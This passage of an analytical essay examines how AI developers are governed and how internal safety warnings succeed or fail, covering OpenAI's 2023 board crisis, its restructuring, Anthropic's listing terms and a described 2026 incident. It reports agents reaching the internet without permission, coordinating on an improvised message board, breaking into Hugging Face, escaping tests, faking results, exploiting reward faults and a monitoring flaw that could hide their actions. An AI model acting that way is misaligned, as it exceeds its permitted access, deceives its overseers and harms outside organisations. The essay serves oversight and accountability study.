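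Over the weekend Microsoft, the venture capital investors and much of the senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

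WilmerHale, a law firm that the board later hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But they controlled little besides the charity. The staff held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and many expected to sell some of it soon. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing their jobs, their colleagues or their access to large computers. If the board had stood firm, it would have kept OpenAI's name and perhaps a few dozen employees, while the research would have continued at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

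The directors' duty to humanity had allowed them to dismiss a successful chief executive without worrying about the share price, but it also weakened their bargaining position. A director who cared only about safe AI could reasonably prefer Altman under some oversight to Altman under none. The other side could work that out, so the board's threat to let the company collapse wasn't very credible.

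The directors also hurt their own case by saying so little. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a vague accusation, with their savings at stake. A documented example of deception might have divided the staff, though that may not have been enough.

Stokel-Walker reports that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about AI safety. In its published summary, OpenAI added that the decision had not arisen from worries about the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings should correct the popular story that the directors saw a frightening model and tried to stop it. They are incomplete, though, because OpenAI published only a summary, and the new board, which had taken Altman back, oversaw the review. A board also learns about safety testing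 largely from the chief executive, so directors who don't believe what he tells them can't oversee safety. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, in which investors and staff could hold conventional shares. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, which a 26% shareholder could not normally do without other shareholders' support. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secures that power. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart had a say in the restructuring because state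 attorneys general protect assets that people have given to charity.

The memorandum also secures the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, even one that the Safety Advisory Group has reviewed and Altman has approved. This is a better power than the directors had in 2023, when they could only remove Altman or put up with him, because the committee can hold back a single model and leave him in his job. Some 700 employees threatened to resign after the directors removed him, and staff are much less likely to do that over a postponed launch.

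Nobody outside OpenAI knows how readily the committee would use this power. In November 2025 its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, has questioned whether a handful of them can do the work. The members also depend on the company's staff for most of what they know about a model.

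The larger weakness is that the Foundation and the company it controls have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics graded the company a year after the memorandum, lists nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as sitting on both boards. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. If removing the company's directors takes a simple majority of the Foundation's board, those two would need at least four colleagues to vote, in effect, against a board they also sit on.

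The memorandum required a second director of this kind within a year, and Christiano's appointment in September 2026 came about six weeks before the deadline. The critics see it as a public relations move because it followed the Hugging Face attack. They may be right, but OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing somebody much less worried. Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

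Some directors also have money at stake outside OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. According to the critics, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, and Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. So although he owns no OpenAI shares, he may gain when OpenAI expands and buys more from these companies. *OpenAI Report Card* is advocacy, but these claims rest on court filings and documents from Musk's lawsuit, and they would be easy to refute if they were wrong.

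Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders for abandoning the charitable purpose he had helped to fund. He lost in 2026, which left the new structure in place but didn't show that the Foundation controls the company in practice. The attorneys general remain the most plausible outside enforcers, because they need neither shares nor a seat on the board. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face attack.

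Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the charity would mostly have handed out grants. She also said that it is hard for directors who sit on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Both judgements seem right. OpenAI has a stronger check on the company than it had in 2023, but most of the people who can use it also sit on the company's board.

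### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI three years before the crisis and designed their own structure. Investors and customers asked Israel that weekend whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. The terms of the 2026 listing suggest he was right, but mainly because Anthropic's outside overseers would find it harder to dismiss the chief executive in the first place.

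The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors through a single share, known as Class T, which has no economic value. Shareholders elect the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The trust cannot choose all four of its directors alone. One of them, the board's seventh director, could break a tie. The trust nominates this person but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

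Suppose three of the trust's four directors wanted to dismiss Amodei and the three directors elected by shareholders did not. The trust's fourth director, whose appointment the founders could have vetoed, would decide. If that seat were empty, the vote would be tied and the motion would fail. A vacancy is a realistic possibility, since *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the trust's seats had been vacant since May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

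The trust can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive only through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*. Anthropic also says in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to new investors, that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer decisions about dangerous releases to the board.

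The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, held by a company that the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many the founders give away. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven that total about 1.7 billion shares, including options. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at about half that, 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly a tenth of the company.

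The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found no founders' share in the first. The company added the share later, before any public investor could object. Without it, investors who bought enough ordinary shares could have elected the three remaining directors and pressed for faster releases.

Amodei doesn't control this share alone. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains, and if no majority forms, its votes follow the public's. A founder can lose their say by leaving, selling too many shares or losing the position for misconduct. So Amodei's co-founders are best placed to remove him. Four of them could vote him off the board, and with the trust's directors they could dismiss him as chief executive. They know the technology and would hear of a problem long before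 any trustee did. But some have worked with him for more than ten years, and they became rich together.

The trustees are more detached and have no financial stake. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic's executives picked the first five. The four in office at the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz, writing about the prospectus on thezvi, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, who has spent his career on AI safety, was one of the original trustees. He left in 2024 for a government post and now oversees OpenAI.

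Others can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic first described it in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The charter in force in October 2026 contained no such override, according to loops, who inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the listing. Employees vote on such questions through a special class of share, and he says their votes are almost entirely proportional to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

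Some kind of override is justified because nobody elects the trustees, and a trust that nobody could correct would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But at OpenAI, the staff and Altman's fellow executives had to threaten to destroy the company to reverse the board's decision. At Anthropic, the corresponding groups could reverse such a decision with a vote. Employees who have given up part of their wealth may well be more independent than OpenAI's were in 2023, but they would still be judging a leader they chose to work for.

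The trust will become more powerful when the founders leave. Their share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover difficult. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he expects this to happen well after the years in which the company thinks AI will transform the world. If he is right, the outside check on the company will be weakest during the most dangerous period.

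Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry an economic interest but generally no votes, so their influence comes from contracts. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed down and missed those targets, it might lose funding just when it needed it. Anthropic has also promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the machines.

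These bills make a pause expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's cloud agreements come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year if spread evenly. In June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep $117 billion more from the listing and a private sale. Together these would cover the cloud bills for roughly four years with no revenue. On Mowshowitz's higher estimate of $800 billion for all computing commitments, the money would last more than two years. A chief executive who said the company couldn't afford to stop for six months would therefore be wrong about the cash, although customers might not come back.

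### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no special body to protect a mission. The table shows who could act against the leader's wishes at each company, and includes OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Developer | Who can remove the leader | Who else can stop a release | Known use of either power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management | None against Hassabis |
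| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg controls its election | Nobody without Zuckerberg's acquiescence | None against Zuckerberg |
| xAI | In practice, probably only Musk | Probably nobody without Musk's acquiescence | None against Musk |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The Safety and Security Committee | Dismissal in 2023, reversed within days; no confirmed halt |
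| Anthropic | A board majority, which the trust cannot assemble alone | The board, by instructing or replacing management | None against Amodei |

Hassabis has the clearest superior of the five. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, could replace him without losing Google's computers or its main source of income. Pichai answers to a board elected by shareholders, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet's control does not have to favour safety, since it could overrule Hassabis if he was reckless, but also if his caution was losing customers. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure so that no single company would control its most powerful AI, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

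Meta's shareholders can complain but can't outvote Zuckerberg. For years activists raised the safety of children on its platforms at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The law eventually made Meta pay, but only long after the first warnings, and a fine is of little use after an irreversible accident. The Legal 500 reports that a plaintiff has also challenged a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

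xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status the year before, without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. A founder with enough votes can apparently drop a public purpose as easily as he adopted it, which is an argument for giving somebody else a veto over the change, as Anthropic did with its trust and California did with the memorandum.

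### Whether legal form predicts conduct

If these arrangements matter, developers with stronger oversight should behave more safely. The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, allows a rough comparison. The institute collected evidence on eight companies for the December 2025 edition from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it into 35 indicators across six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

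Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than people.

The two public benefit corporations came first and second. If corporate form had nothing to do with the grades, those two would take the top two of eight places by luck once in 28 times (about 4%), or once in ten among the five American companies alone. Closer inspection removes most of this modest evidence for the special forms.

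OpenAI had been a public benefit corporation for only a few weeks when the index came out, so the experts were mostly grading what it had done under the old structure. They also considered company structure as part of governance, so an unusual form could raise a grade without changing anyone's behaviour. People who worry about AI are also more likely both to choose an unusual form and to spend money on safety. Amodei, for example, would probably have hired safety researchers at an ordinary company too.

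Alphabet and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders control the votes, yet Alphabet's Google DeepMind scored much closer to Anthropic than to Meta. Legal form therefore doesn't explain the difference between Google DeepMind and Meta. The explanation may be Hassabis's long interest in safety, Google's older research culture, or the fact that Meta was then publishing its models' weights. No statistical method can separate these causes, because there are only eight companies and they differ in far more than eight ways.

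The index also rewards what companies publish, which is easier to observe than what they do. Seven months after OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade therefore didn't guarantee that a company could contain its own systems. It wasn't necessarily wrong, though, since a less careful developer might have had a worse accident or concealed it.

A few cases can disprove a general claim. OpenAI's crisis shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive does not guarantee control, and xAI's change of status shows that a public purpose can be temporary. To show that a structure works, it would have to stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead, and the decision would have to hold while rivals took the customers. No developer has publicly passed that test. Christiano advises judging every developer, including OpenAI, by behaviour and results that outsiders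 can verify. For that, outsiders need evidence from employees or assessors embedded in the company.

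## How safety work succeeds or fails inside a developer

The first person to notice a dangerous model usually can't stop it. That person might be a security engineer who gets an odd alert, or a researcher who reads a transcript in which a model plans something it shouldn't do. Their warning helps only if it reaches someone who can halt the run or the release and who takes it seriously.

A safety warning can fail at five points. The developer may not monitor the activity where the problem occurs, so nobody notices it. Someone who does notice may not know whom to tell, particularly if the alignment team thinks it is a security matter and the security team thinks it is an alignment matter. The person who reviews the warning may report to the head of the product it would delay. A deadline may leave so little time that the developer treats an unfinished investigation as an all-clear. Or the person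 who noticed the problem may say nothing for fear of being fired.

Suppose a warning gets past each of these points 90% of the time. It then gets past all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a company can lose about four warnings in ten even when every part of it works fairly well. A second route to the top, equally reliable and fully independent, would raise the share that gets through to 83%. Real routes overlap because they pass through the same managers, so the gain would be smaller. But adding a route can be easier than perfecting an existing one, which is the main argument for internal auditors, whistleblower channels and outside assessors.

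### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear power station has both properties, so small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. These technologies are also hard to manage, because complexity calls for operators who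 can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that run complex, fast-moving operations with remarkably few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These high-reliability organisations, as the group called them, train constantly, keep spare capacity and treat small errors as warnings of larger ones. Senior officers command routine work, but in a crisis whoever understands the problem takes charge. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a formal commendation the next day.

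Both theories are imperfect guides to AI. Perrow's is hard to refute, because investigators can find complexity behind almost any accident, and a good safety record may only be luck. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded and whose equipment changed slowly. A frontier developer replaces its most dangerous equipment every few months, and it can lose customers to rivals if it pauses for safety, a pressure that an aircraft carrier's crew doesn't face when it stops to look for a lost tool. The theories disagree mainly about what to do with technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow wanted society to abandon some of them, whereas the Berkeley findings suggest that enough money and discipline can keep at least some of them safe.

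### Challenger and the 737 MAX

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how competent people can get used to a danger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and the designers did not expect the gas to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage, studied it, and decided that a margin of safety remained, so the shuttle flew again. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers accepted more of it, partly because the previous shuttle had returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group starts treating a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and NASA's engineers recorded the damage and took it through formal reviews.

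On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast temperature was much lower. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers discussed it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company dropped its objection. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the objection. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

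Thiokol's engineers had argued from the flights with damaged O-rings, which included both warm and cold days. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident looked at all the flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 0.3%. NASA and Thiokol had this evidence, but nobody put it together the evening before the launch. The managers had also in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when engineers usually had to prove it was safe.

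Vaughan did not think that NASA's managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Commercial pressure played a larger part at Boeing. Airbus announced a more efficient A320 in December 2010, and Boeing responded by fitting new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up led Boeing to hide the limitations of the resulting 737 MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so it had a reason to play down MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

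Some of the reviewers worked for Boeing, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

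### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates when the company's staff could have noticed the break-in.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
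| 27 June | A security alarm led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alarm led them to an administrator-level break-in on a shared server | The company rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
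| 19–20 July | A third alarm led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The most important warning did not get through to the leaders in charge of OpenAI's incident response. The people who responded to the alarm on 27 June worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders. If they had understood, they might not have resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

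OpenAI was also slow to recognise the attack as its own. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases this account on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, mostly where employees used models for coding, and much less in research runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

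OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which resembles Perrow's kind of explanation. Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company on 16 November and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Perrow's explanation fits the complexity of the system, since agents found a use for a shared server that nobody had planned. But the system was loosely coupled. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery on 20 July, and staff could have stopped the test at any time and lost only some work. Bonta's explanation therefore fits better, although no court has tested his allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out.

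The 80 or more incidents that Bonta's office attributes to OpenAI are also hard to reconcile with "rare". METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents defied their users, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An OpenAI spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. It is fair to object to OpenAI being singled out, but a problem shared by every major lab makes the attack look less unusual.

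There are signs of normalisation too. OpenAI says it is common for models to find unintended ways to earn a reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models received rewards after exploiting faults in their environment when the proper tools weren't working. Staff who see this often may stop treating it as a warning. But OpenAI's account records the advice of 27 June without the reasoning behind it, so normalisation is only a plausible reading. Vaughan needed years of NASA's documents to establish that normalisation had occurred there.

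Since the attack, OpenAI has expected the teams on call for a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The pause rule makes sense even if most alarms are false. If a pause loses one day's work and a breach does damage equal to 100 days' work, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%. Without a rule, the person on call might wait for more evidence, because they see the lost day immediately while most of the damage would fall on others. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run. These changes directly address the failure of 27 June, though they did not stop another model from getting online in September.

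Almost all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI limited its scope to 26 June–13 July, and it did not cover the company's own investigation or planned fixes. The three researchers spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The report is good evidence about the agents, but it can't establish which managers missed what.

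Anthropic announced a different failure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that Anthropic and Meta had each reported such escapes after internal reviews. Either Anthropic's monitoring took longer than OpenAI's to find a problem, or someone there noticed the first breach in April and the news took more than three months to become public. Anthropic's breaches involved far fewer agents than OpenAI's, but its outward caution evidently didn't give it better detection.

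Anthropic was not unusual in disclosing late. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and some only after independent researchers found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises to err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

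### Where to put the safety team

In the same month as the attack, OpenAI merged its safety department into research. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the department, left the company, and safety now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

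The attack partly supports Chen's argument. If training rewards agents for breaking out of their environment, a separate team that tests the finished model may notice the behaviour, but only the people who design the training can easily remove the cause. Safety staff who work alongside those designers also hear about problems that never reach a formal report.

However, a separate safety team is not very independent if it has no budget or veto of its own. The commission on the Challenger disaster recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, with a head who reported directly to NASA's administrator. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that the safety staff still depended on the programme for money and lacked the authority to challenge it.

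OpenAI's earlier separate teams had similar trouble. In May 2024, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's former leaders, claimed the company had broken a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman later repeated the promise. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year, and that OpenAI then spread the team's work across several others.

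The merger probably reduced independence less than it appears to. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, and when the two conflict she has to weigh them against each other herself. It would be better to put the people who build safeguards inside research and keep the people who evaluate those safeguards outside it.

The "three lines of defence", a framework from banking and other industries, separates risk management into three roles. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied it to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the researchers and engineers who build a model and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk and safety specialists who set standards and challenge the builders. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines work and report their findings directly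 to the board.

At OpenAI, the second line includes the Safety Advisory Group. Internal auditors would not have caught the agents, but they could have reviewed old alarms and checked what happened after each one. If they had picked the alarm of 27 June, the board of directors might have heard about the message board before the company resumed testing.

Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* also describes the limits of internal audit. Auditors add friction, senior managers can capture them, and they are only useful if they know enough to spot a bad practice. Few people can audit both a company's procedures and its reinforcement learning. The three lines model doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis. Boards should still adopt the model,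 because it costs little compared with a training run, but they should test it by sending false warnings up the reporting chain and counting how many get through.

### Speaking up and leaving

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details (Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

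OpenAI gives a different account. It said the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their public letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In 2024, the company had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, including a member of the Superalignment team, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported.

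Outsiders can't tell who is right about what happened in October. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel matters. Whatever its motives, colleagues who don't know what the three employees did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to have none. By contrast, the Carl Vinson's officers publicly praised a sailor for reporting his own mistake.

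California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a danger or a breach of the act. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and reports this to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The act ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, tell the person each month what they are doing about the report, and inform their directors every quarter.

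METR is not on that list, so the act does not protect an employee who takes a concern there without permission, however serious the concern. The three researchers could argue that OpenAI punished them for what they said internally, since Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning. They would still have to show that the concern was serious enough and contributed to the dismissal. California's older whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking, and much dangerous AI work is legal. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 sought to protect AI workers, including those who report dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

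Contracts can silence people whom the law would protect. Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI removed terms that had required employees to keep quiet and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted. Under those terms, resigning in protest could have been very expensive for an employee.

An employee who resigns loses access to information and any say in the next decision. Leike's complaint about computing power drew attention to a broken promise, if he was right, but after leaving he could no longer press the company to keep it. Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September had more effect outside the company, and KJZZ reports that it attracted lawmakers' attention. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that when one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to do the same. That could happen if many colleagues privately agree and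 are waiting for somebody to go first. A single resignation has far less power than the mass threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 unless the person has specific facts to disclose, and a confidentiality agreement may still cover those facts.

### What embedded assessors can see

Embedded assessors could avoid several of these obstacles because they work inside the developer but can publish, and the developer doesn't control their careers. After Anthropic promised to admit them, Altman said in September that OpenAI would offer "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts the work towards its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six technology companies signed in September.

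In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, examined OpenAI's monitoring system and found several flaws that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

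The table shows what each of the four will examine, mostly from OpenAI's terms as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader review of monitoring still under negotiation |
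| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

**Access.** The assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. But they can't read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but an employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to want the company involved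 first.

**Publication and disputes.** Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the gap weakens its conclusions. This is better than the pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, but readers still would not see the missing evidence.

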